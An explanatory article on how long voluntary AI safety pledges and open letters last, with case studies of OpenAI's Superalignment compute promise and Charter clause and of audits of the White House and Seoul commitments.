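# How long voluntary AI safety pledges and public letters last, and why

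## What the pledges and letters are, and what it means for them to last

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that a company or state makes about its own conduct and that no law requires it to make. A public letter is a signed text in which prominent people or employees ask others to do something, and sometimes make commitments themselves. Both have appeared in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2015. The early ones were largely about autonomous weapons. Since OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, most have been about how companies train, test and release their most capable systems.

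The promises come mainly from a few frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what any AI system can do. These are usually Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The frontier moves, which affects what a promise covers. The commitments seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 applied only to future "frontier models" better than the systems then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*.

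Companies develop and release AI models in stages, and a pledge can apply to any of them. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model acquires its basic abilities by training on a body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls this the longest and most expensive stage. The later stages are further training, testing, use inside the company and release to customers. A pledge to test a model before release doesn't cover how the company's own staff use it before then.

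A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The developer names these capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks, and tests its models for them. It also sets thresholds and specifies which safeguards must be in place once a model crosses one. Some frameworks include a pause pledge, which is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are not ready. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and points out that the companies define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results themselves.

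### Five kinds of text

The texts differ in who is to act, and on what terms.

Some letters ask for no particular action. In May 2023, AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a US non-profit, wanted to make it easier for people to voice such worries. Signers can't break a statement of concern like this, and can only stop believing it or keep acting as though it were false.

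A call on others to act specifies an act and who should perform it. The standard AI example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in March of that year. The signers asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the company Stability AI, among the signers. Mostaque's signature came close to a promise, since he helped run one of the laboratories that the letter asked to stop. Later calls drew support from other groups. Teachers' and actors' unions endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and in November 2026 at least 80 researchers, executives and academics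 signed a "misanthropic statement" against Anthropic just before its stock-market listing, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

In a unilateral pledge, the maker promises to do something whatever others do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one on 30 November 2026. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that he said Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also announced an experimental rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The delay happens once and has an end date, while the waiting period is a standing rule that applies to each such model. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues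 during the delay, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

A conditional pledge binds its maker only if others act the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Sometimes the condition is unstated. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would match a commitment on outside evaluators that Anthropic had just made (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). A promise to match a rival leaves open what happens if the rival drops out. Conditions are attractive because a company that stops alone may lose ground. The signers of the 2023 pause letter allowed for this by asking for a pause that would "include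 all key actors".

Finally, there are joint pledges, which companies make together with a government. The model is the White House commitments of July 2023, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test the security of their systems before deployment, share information about managing risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the US privacy group EPIC. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not detail who would audit the technology, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS.

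In 2023 the companies made the pledges and the government announced them, but governments have since signed such texts themselves. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text allows for its measures to become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Six heads of state and government signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). One of its three commitments is a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The other two concern accountability and information sharing with early warning, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026).

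A joint pledge can require each signer to make a further pledge of its own. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies jointly pledged to publish safety frameworks, which are themselves pledges to the public. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying that the companies had also committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. Half a year earlier, at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

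### The main texts, 2015 to 2026

| Date | Text | Who signed or made it | What they asked or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Open letter on autonomous weapons | AI and robotics researchers, with other public figures | Asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Researchers and others, after a Future of Life Institute conference | Endorsed principles, among them that people should plan for advanced AI with commensurate care |
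| June 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Google | Promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| July 2018 | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Companies and individual researchers | Promised neither to take part in nor to support the development or use of such weapons |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | 31,810 signers by the Future of Life Institute's count | Asked laboratories to halt training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months |
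| May 2023 | Statement on AI Extinction Risk | AI experts and public figures | Asked the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven US companies | Promised security tests before release, shared risk information, cybersecurity spending |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Promised safeguards that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a pause if they lag |
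| November 2023 | Bletchley testing agreement | Four developers | Promised to open systems to testing before deployment |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies at first, others later | Promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models with unmanageable risks |
| Autumn 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 134,015 signers by the Future of Life Institute's count | Asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
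| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Unions, religious bodies, advocacy groups | Asked that humans stay in charge of AI |
| September 2026 | Evaluator pledges | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
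| November 2026 | Paris Call | Six governments, ten companies, four civil-society bodies | Promised common evaluation, accountability, and shared information |
| November 2026 | "Misanthropic statement" | At least 80 researchers, executives and academics | Asked people to reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company |
| November 2026 | Training delay and waiting period | Anthropic | Promised to start pre-training at least six weeks late, and to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors |

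### Four tests of durability

People who say that a pledge has lasted may mean quite different things. Four questions keep the meanings apart:

1. Is the text still in force?
2. Did the maker do what it promised?
3. Did the maker do it when it was costly?
4. Does practice differ from what it would have been without the promise?

The question about the text is the easiest to answer, because anyone who has kept the old version of a web page can compare it with the new one and see whether the company withdrew or rewrote its promise. Some promises have an end date, and a promise that ends on schedule has not failed. For example, if Anthropic begins pre-training in late January, its six-week delay will have ended as planned.

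Outsiders often cannot tell from public material whether the maker of a pledge complied, meaning that it did what it promised. A security test, for example, leaves no public trace unless the company publishes one. In the judgement of one analyst, Rost, self-reporting is the only accountability mechanism behind the voluntary commitments, which explains why a company's statement that it complied is weak evidence by itself.

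A pledge is tested only when keeping it would hurt the company, such as when a rival is about to launch, a large customer wants the safeguard removed, or a delay would reduce revenue. Until then, nobody knows how much the pledge is worth. OpenAI said that its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard. Such claims are relevant evidence, but a company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to overstate the harm, and outsiders can rarely check.

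The last and hardest of the four questions is what would have happened without the pledge or letter. A company can promise what it already does. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy eight months before it promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so the Seoul pledge cannot be why the policy exists, though it may have helped to keep it in place. An investigator can compare signers with companies that did not sign, or compare a signer's conduct before and after. Neither comparison isolates the pledge's effect, because companies choose whether to sign, and those already inclined to test are probably the most willing to promise tests.

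The same questions apply to a public letter, except that the act to look for is the one the signers asked of others. We can therefore learn almost nothing from whether the text still stands. For example, in 2026, about three years after the pause letter appeared, its web page still invited new signatures for a pause of "at least 6 months".

Whether a pledge has lasted can depend on what one checks, as an invented case shows. Suppose a developer, Ostrel, promises in 2027 to give outside testers thirty days with every new model before release. It keeps the promise for its first two models, which it releases when no rival is about to launch. Then a rival announces a competing product for the following week, and Ostrel releases its third model after giving the testers only four days. The promise stays on the company's website unchanged. Anyone who checks only the text will report that the pledge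 has held, and a tally of compliance will show a respectable two models out of three. Neither check shows that Ostrel broke the promise the only time keeping it would have meant releasing after a rival.

The third model has a fault that a full month of testing would probably have caught. Several banks that bought it now require in their contracts that any model they take from Ostrel first undergo a thirty-day outside test. Two years later, a new chief executive deletes the promise from the website. The testing continues, even for a model that Ostrel is racing to release before its rival, because the banks would otherwise refuse it. The pledge still has an effect after its deletion if the banks' lawyers copied the thirty days from Ostrel's web page, but not if the banks' insurers would have demanded such a test from every supplier anyway.

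## How the wording of a pledge decides whether anyone can tell it was broken

It was easy to tell that Ostrel, the invented developer, had broken its pledge because it had promised a fixed number of days before every release. Few real pledges are so exact. To tell whether a pledge has been broken, a reader needs to find six things in the text: whom it binds, the act, the quantity, the deadline or trigger, who judges compliance, and how the maker may change the pledge.

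One recent duty at OpenAI has nearly all of these. In October 2025 the company signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as part of a deal that let it restructure. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, had one year to add a director who served only on the non-profit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. An agreement with a state official is more than a pledge, but the case shows why exact wording is useful, because even these critics conceded that OpenAI had met the requirement, though they thought it had missed the intent.

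How a pledge fails depends on what its wording leaves out. If a company promises only that "we" will do something, each department can leave the job to another. The company may also lack the power to act alone, for instance because an investor can veto the action.

When a pledge describes an action loosely, a weak version of that action can count as keeping the pledge. In 2023, AI companies promised the White House they would reward outsiders who report flaws in their systems. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman points out that even a programme that excludes many problems with the models "arguably complies".

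If a pledge doesn't state a quantity, its maker can satisfy it with a single test or a handful of chips. A percentage helps only if readers know what it is a percentage of. A pledge with no deadline can't be broken by delay. Some pledges instead take effect when a particular event happens, and if outsiders can't observe that event, they can't know that the duty has begun. If nobody else has the job of judging a pledge, its maker decides whether it was kept.

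Writers of pledges most easily forget to include a rule for changes, such as a competitor clause. Without such a rule, a company can rewrite its promise without notice. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

### A fifth of the computing power

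On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is computing power, in practice the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

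The sentence has a number and an end date, so it looks checkable. Each phrase turns out to leave something open.

The first difficulty is that OpenAI did not make clear who would receive the compute. At the top of the announcement, it introduced the team and then promised the compute to "this effort", so readers could easily think it was promised to the team. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. On a strict reading, OpenAI promised the compute to a research problem, and the team had no claim to all of it.

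The percentage applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Many people missed this, including the South China Morning Post, which left out the words "to date" and wrote of a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". That sounds like a share of a growing total. OpenAI did not define "secured", which could cover chips on order as well as chips already running. It also did not say whether to measure compute by the number of chips or by the work they can do, although an old chip does far less than a new one.

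The phrase "over the next four years" in OpenAI's pledge sets an end date of July 2027 but no yearly amounts. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source familiar with the team who said its members never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% at first with most of it in the final year.

A simple example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose a company can do 100 units of computing in the year after its promise and its capacity doubles each year, to 200, 400 and then 800 units, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. The doubling is an assumption, not OpenAI's real growth.

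| How one reads "20%" | Units owed over four years | Share of all the company's computing |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of current capacity, every year | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original capacity, every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| A twentieth of the original capacity, every year | 20 | 1.3% |

The largest reading of the pledge requires the company to provide fifteen times as much as the smallest. The back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source mentioned totals 20 units, the same as the smallest reading, but most of them are due in the fourth year.

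In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Kahn reported that OpenAI had never come close to giving the team the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. In quarterly budget reviews, the team received far less compute than promised, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. One disagreed and said the team had lacked compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

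By then OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. This followed Sutskever's departure, which became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike's resignation two days later. Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

Two years later, a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, gave more detail. Its sources included four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They put the team's share of the company's compute at 1 to 2%, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for work that made money.

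These accounts call for some caution because they come from unnamed people, some of whom had lost an internal fight. But Kahn's sources spoke despite fearing for their jobs or their shares, since OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman said the company had never used this power and was changing the paperwork. OpenAI had appointed nobody to judge whether it kept its promise, so outsiders depended on employees who risked a good deal of money by talking.

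The promise's wording then changed as people repeated it. In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety", in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024). They left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence with AI safety in general. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI answered that it would uphold the promise "over multiple years". That is looser than the original four years. Altman wrote on social media that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

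Altman's version is easier to keep than the original because it counts all safety efforts, including work to make products such as ChatGPT safe. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's research as an addition to that work. Altman's version also sounds bigger, because a reader who sees "20% of the computing resources" with no date will think of everything the company owns.

Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on how one reads the announcement. OpenAI did not give its "chief basic research bet" anything like a fifth of its compute, and it never told the team when more would come. Anyone who reads the announcement as a promise to the team will conclude that OpenAI broke it within a year. On the strictest reading, nobody can say before July 2027 whether OpenAI broke it, because a share of 1 or 2% in the early years fits a schedule that leaves most of the compute for the end. Murati's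 reported remark is strong evidence that no such schedule existed, but the wording doesn't rule one out.

### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was a small non-profit laboratory. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stretch of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, had argued for the clause, according to Tech Brew's description of his notes.

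In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. This is among the boldest promises any AI company has made, but its conditions are vague. The rival must share OpenAI's values and care about safety, and OpenAI set no standard for either. The rival must also be close to AGI. According to the Charter, a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can observe that chance, and forecasters' estimates of it vary widely. Even if everyone agreed on an estimate, the words "typical" and "might" would let OpenAI reject the test.

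No one has the job of declaring the trigger met, so in practice the decision falls to OpenAI, which would have to announce that a competitor was both trustworthy and ahead, and then give up its own business. The company could avoid the duty at any time by judging, perhaps honestly, that the rival was not careful enough, that AGI was more than two years away, or that OpenAI itself would get there first.

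What OpenAI promised to do is also vague. It said it would settle the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", so a reader can't tell whether it would stop training models, stop selling them, or hand over its staff and chips. A merger would be the most complete form of assistance, but OpenAI may have given up its freedom to merge. According to *New Yorker* passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger while OpenAI was closing an investment deal with Microsoft in 2019. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, and Altman says he doesn't remember this. OpenAI would still have been free to stop competing or to help a rival in other ways, so Amodei's figure is best read as an expression of anger.

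It is unclear whether the clause still applies. In April 2026 OpenAI published five new principles that leave it out. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods in which OpenAI will need "to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the principles with the Charter and reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer rival. The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion, because Altman neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it, and OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the clause, in June 2026. That same month, however, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work.

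### Exact promises age and vague ones survive

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was in doubt after ten months. The Charter clause was still in place after eight years, although it would require far more of the company. Much of the difference comes from the wording. Because the compute promise named a figure, Leike's team could demand that share, reporters could compare it with the budget, and senators could ask about it. Had OpenAI promised "substantial resources", Leike's complaint would have looked like an ordinary dispute over a manager's budget. No rival's progress has put the Charter clause to a similar test, because OpenAI can always say that the clause's conditions have not been met.

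Exact pledges have drawbacks, particularly in a field that changes this fast. In the invented example above, a fifth of the original capacity is only 2.5% of what the company runs in the fourth year, so OpenAI could keep such a promise exactly while the share shrank to very little. A pledge of a fifth of current capacity would keep its meaning, but by then the company would have to provide eight times as much, and few companies would sign that. Exact duties also make it easier for a company to do only the minimum. After Christiano's appointment, for example, just two of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors served only on the non-profit's board.

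The best argument for flexible wording is that people who write AI pledges don't yet know which precautions will matter. Altman gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to release. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to release its systems gradually and learn from each. If OpenAI had promised never to publish the weights of a model that powerful, it would by now have had to keep a useless promise or break it and make its next promise harder to believe. The same argument applies to OpenAI's pledge of compute to the Superalignment team. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for rigorous testing and "empirical understanding", which Kahn took as a shift away from theoretical work on future systems.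 If they were right, reserving the compute for the original plan would have wasted it. Flexible pledges are also quick to agree on, and some of the people Transformer interviewed valued them as prototypes that lawmakers could study before writing rules.

But whoever decides what experience has taught usually also pays for the safeguard, so outsiders can't tell whether a company changed its pledge because it learned something or because the pledge was expensive. A vague pledge also benefits a company immediately. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the compute promise was "a pretty effective retention tool", and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter clause as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives, though the company hadn't had to stop competing with anyone to get this credit.

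Objections to exact wording mostly concern the content of a promise, such as which research to fund or which model to hold back, and apply much less to exact procedures. OpenAI could have let others check on it by publishing the share of its compute that went to alignment each year, having an outside accountant confirm the figure, and giving its reasons before changing the target. These steps would have left it free to redirect its compute and would not have required it to know in 2023 what research would look like in 2027.

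Altman promises in his new principles that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he sets no notice period and appoints nobody to check. The stop-and-assist clause is an early test of that promise. OpenAI can simply confirm the clause if it still applies, but otherwise it owes the public an explanation, which Altman did not give when he published the principles.

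## What audits of AI companies' promises have found

Nobody set up a way to check whether AI companies kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place, so they have lasted by the easiest test, which is whether the text is still in force.

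The job of checking whether AI companies kept their promises has fallen to academics and non-profits. They rely mostly on what companies publish, and they assess different things, which is why OpenAI can score 83% in one audit and a C in another. In an early attempt in 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, compared companies' policies with 42 practices that the British government recommended. No company followed more than 82% of them, though these were government recommendations rather than promises the companies had made.

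### Thirty questions about eight commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on phrases from the text. On each question, a company earned a point if it had published enough to show that it did what the phrase describes, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

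Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest. Two people flipping coins would agree on about half the pairs, so this is less agreement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to "protect children" without specifying what would count as doing so.

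The published version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives the average score as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%, or four indicators.

The companies did worst at securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Elsewhere in the same paper, this average is 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which is given zero in the text but full marks in a chart in the paper's longer version.

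The companies did best at marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92.2%. That average is raised by the eight of the 16 companies that don't make models that produce sound or images, because the researchers gave them full marks by default. The other eight averaged 83.9%. Anthropic was one of the companies given full marks by default, and without those four points its overall score would be 20 out of 26, or 77%.

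### Amazon's score, point by point

Amazon met 20 of the 30 indicators, for a score of 66.7%. The table shows where it gained and lost points.

| Commitment | Amazon | Average of the 16 | Why Amazon lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own model to find its faults | 1 of 3 | 35% | No evidence of outside red-teamers, or of tests for some listed risks |
| Sharing information about risks | 3 of 4 | 53% | No evidence of sharing with governments |
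| Securing model weights | 1 of 3 | 17% | No evidence of a programme against insider threats, or of restricted access |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 1 of 2 | 34% | No evidence of a new bounty, contest or prize |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 of 4 | 92% | None lost |
| Reporting publicly on models | 6 of 7 | 64% | Described adversarial tests but not their results |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | 55% | No evidence that it empowers its trust and safety team |
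| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | 35% | Offered only commercial services for research, and nothing to help citizens understand AI |

Some points were easy to earn. Amazon received the point for visual content by saying that every image and video from its Nova models carries a digital watermark. It received the audio point by default because Nova produced no sound.

Other points depended on judgement. Amazon described repeated red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, truthfulness and fairness. But the White House text also lists a model's ability to copy itself and the effects of giving it tools, and the researchers found no sign that Amazon tested for either, so it got a zero. Amazon also got a zero for research on society's greatest challenges, because the researchers decided that selling services to companies that use AI to develop drugs and save energy was ordinary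 business and shouldn't count.

At least one of the zeros looks doubtful. The researchers wrote that they found no relevant evidence of external red-teaming at Amazon, but in explaining a different score they noted that Amazon reports using it, though without giving results. They may have wanted more detail before awarding the point, but they don't say so.

A company's total score also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven, counts more than twice as much as securing model weights, which has three. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, Amazon's score would fall to 61%.

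### What a zero means

For six of Amazon's ten zeros, the researchers found either no evidence at all or none about the Nova models. The main objection to the audit is that it counts a lack of disclosure as failure, so a company with excellent security that never wrote about it would get the same zeros as a company with no security.

Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and that a company may well have kept the others without leaving public evidence. They also accept that publishing everything about how a company guards its weights could help thieves. But they argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public and say they favour transparency. They add that at least one company met each of the indicators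 on securing weights, which suggests that the others could disclose more without harming themselves.

The reply is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but a score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Eleven companies gave the public no evidence that they protect their model weights as promised, and the audit can't show how many of them actually fail to. Some of them have few or no weights to protect, since Wang and colleagues note that several signers largely don't develop models.

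Scoring disclosure can also give a company credit for a practice it describes but doesn't follow. OpenAI, for instance, earned the point for advancing AI safety research even though the period scored included May 2024, when it disbanded its Superalignment team amid complaints that it had withheld promised computing power. The researchers' rules excluded those complaints because they came from employees through the press. The researchers also gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though they thought that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

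Asking the companies directly doesn't solve the problem. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* did so a year after the first commitments, and six of the seven original signers answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and rewarding outside reports. Companies also tend to describe their own records generously. Salesforce, for example, took credit for rewarding people who find flaws without specifying that the programme covers its AI systems. Wang and colleagues prefer the approach of Anthropic, which keeps a page listing each commitment beside what it has done about it. Outsiders can use such a page to see which claims to check, though it doesn't prove compliance.

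### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are easier to audit because they call for a specific document by a set date. The signers promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework was to define the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Companies may change their approach but must publish updates that include their reasons, according to the copy of the commitments in AGORA, an archive of AI policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

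Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the 16 companies, already had a framework or published one that month. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the rest in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison below checks the original signers against the March 2025 version of that list.

| Position in March 2025 | Original signers |
|---|---|
| Had a framework by the time of the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
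| Published one after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published none | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the 16 original signers had published a framework by the deadline or within weeks of it. Four companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added signers as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. One of the four, the coding company Magic, had published a framework in July 2024. The chipmaker Nvidia had no framework in March 2025 but had published one by December, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published frameworks among 20 signers. The other two,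 01.AI and Minimax, still had none. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also had none in the middle of 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded in February 2025 that most of the signers had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, though Meta and xAI appear on METR's list of companies with a framework. The two counts are compatible because METR records whether a company published a document, while The Midas Project checked whether it had done everything it agreed to do.

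Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and called the release experimental. About three weeks later, it published a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments in its handling of the release. Google replied that it was keeping them.

The Seoul text doesn't settle whether Google was late. The companies agreed to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but they set no deadline for publishing a model's test results and didn't say whether an experimental release counts as a release. The critics have the stronger argument about the commitment's purpose, because people were using the model for weeks before anyone outside Google could read how the company had tested it. But to show that Google was late, a reader has to add a deadline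 that the signers left out. The signers could have prevented most of the dispute by promising to publish test results "before any public release, including experimental ones."

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, examined what the 12 published frameworks would oblige a company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, under four headings: how a company identifies risks, analyses them and reduces them, and who is in charge.

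Anthropic scored highest with 34%. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which would score 51%. A company with the median score could nearly triple it by copying clauses that its competitors have already adopted.

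Companies could gain the most from copying one another in governance, where the combined best practice scores 75% and the median company 20%. They could gain the least in the analysis of risks, where the combined figure is only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can adopt practices such as internal audits and chief risk officers from other industries, but nobody has yet worked out good ways to measure some of the risks of advanced AI. That makes the low governance scores harder to excuse. Seven of the 12 companies got zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

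Many of the clauses also leave the decision to the company. In their frameworks, companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", and they often don't say who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers conclude that outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

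They also found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without clear justification. Signers of the Seoul promise agreed to give public reasons when their approach changed, so a signer that weakens its framework without explanation has broken that part of the promise, even if it had good reasons for the change.

No company promised to meet SaferAI's 65 criteria, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. Several of the criteria come from earlier work by the researchers' own institute. Companies might also reasonably object that a field a few years old shouldn't have to match the nuclear power industry. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural at this stage. They also warn that a framework may not reflect what a company does. A developer might take precautions that its framework omits, or fail to take some that it includes.

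### Grades from a campaigning institute

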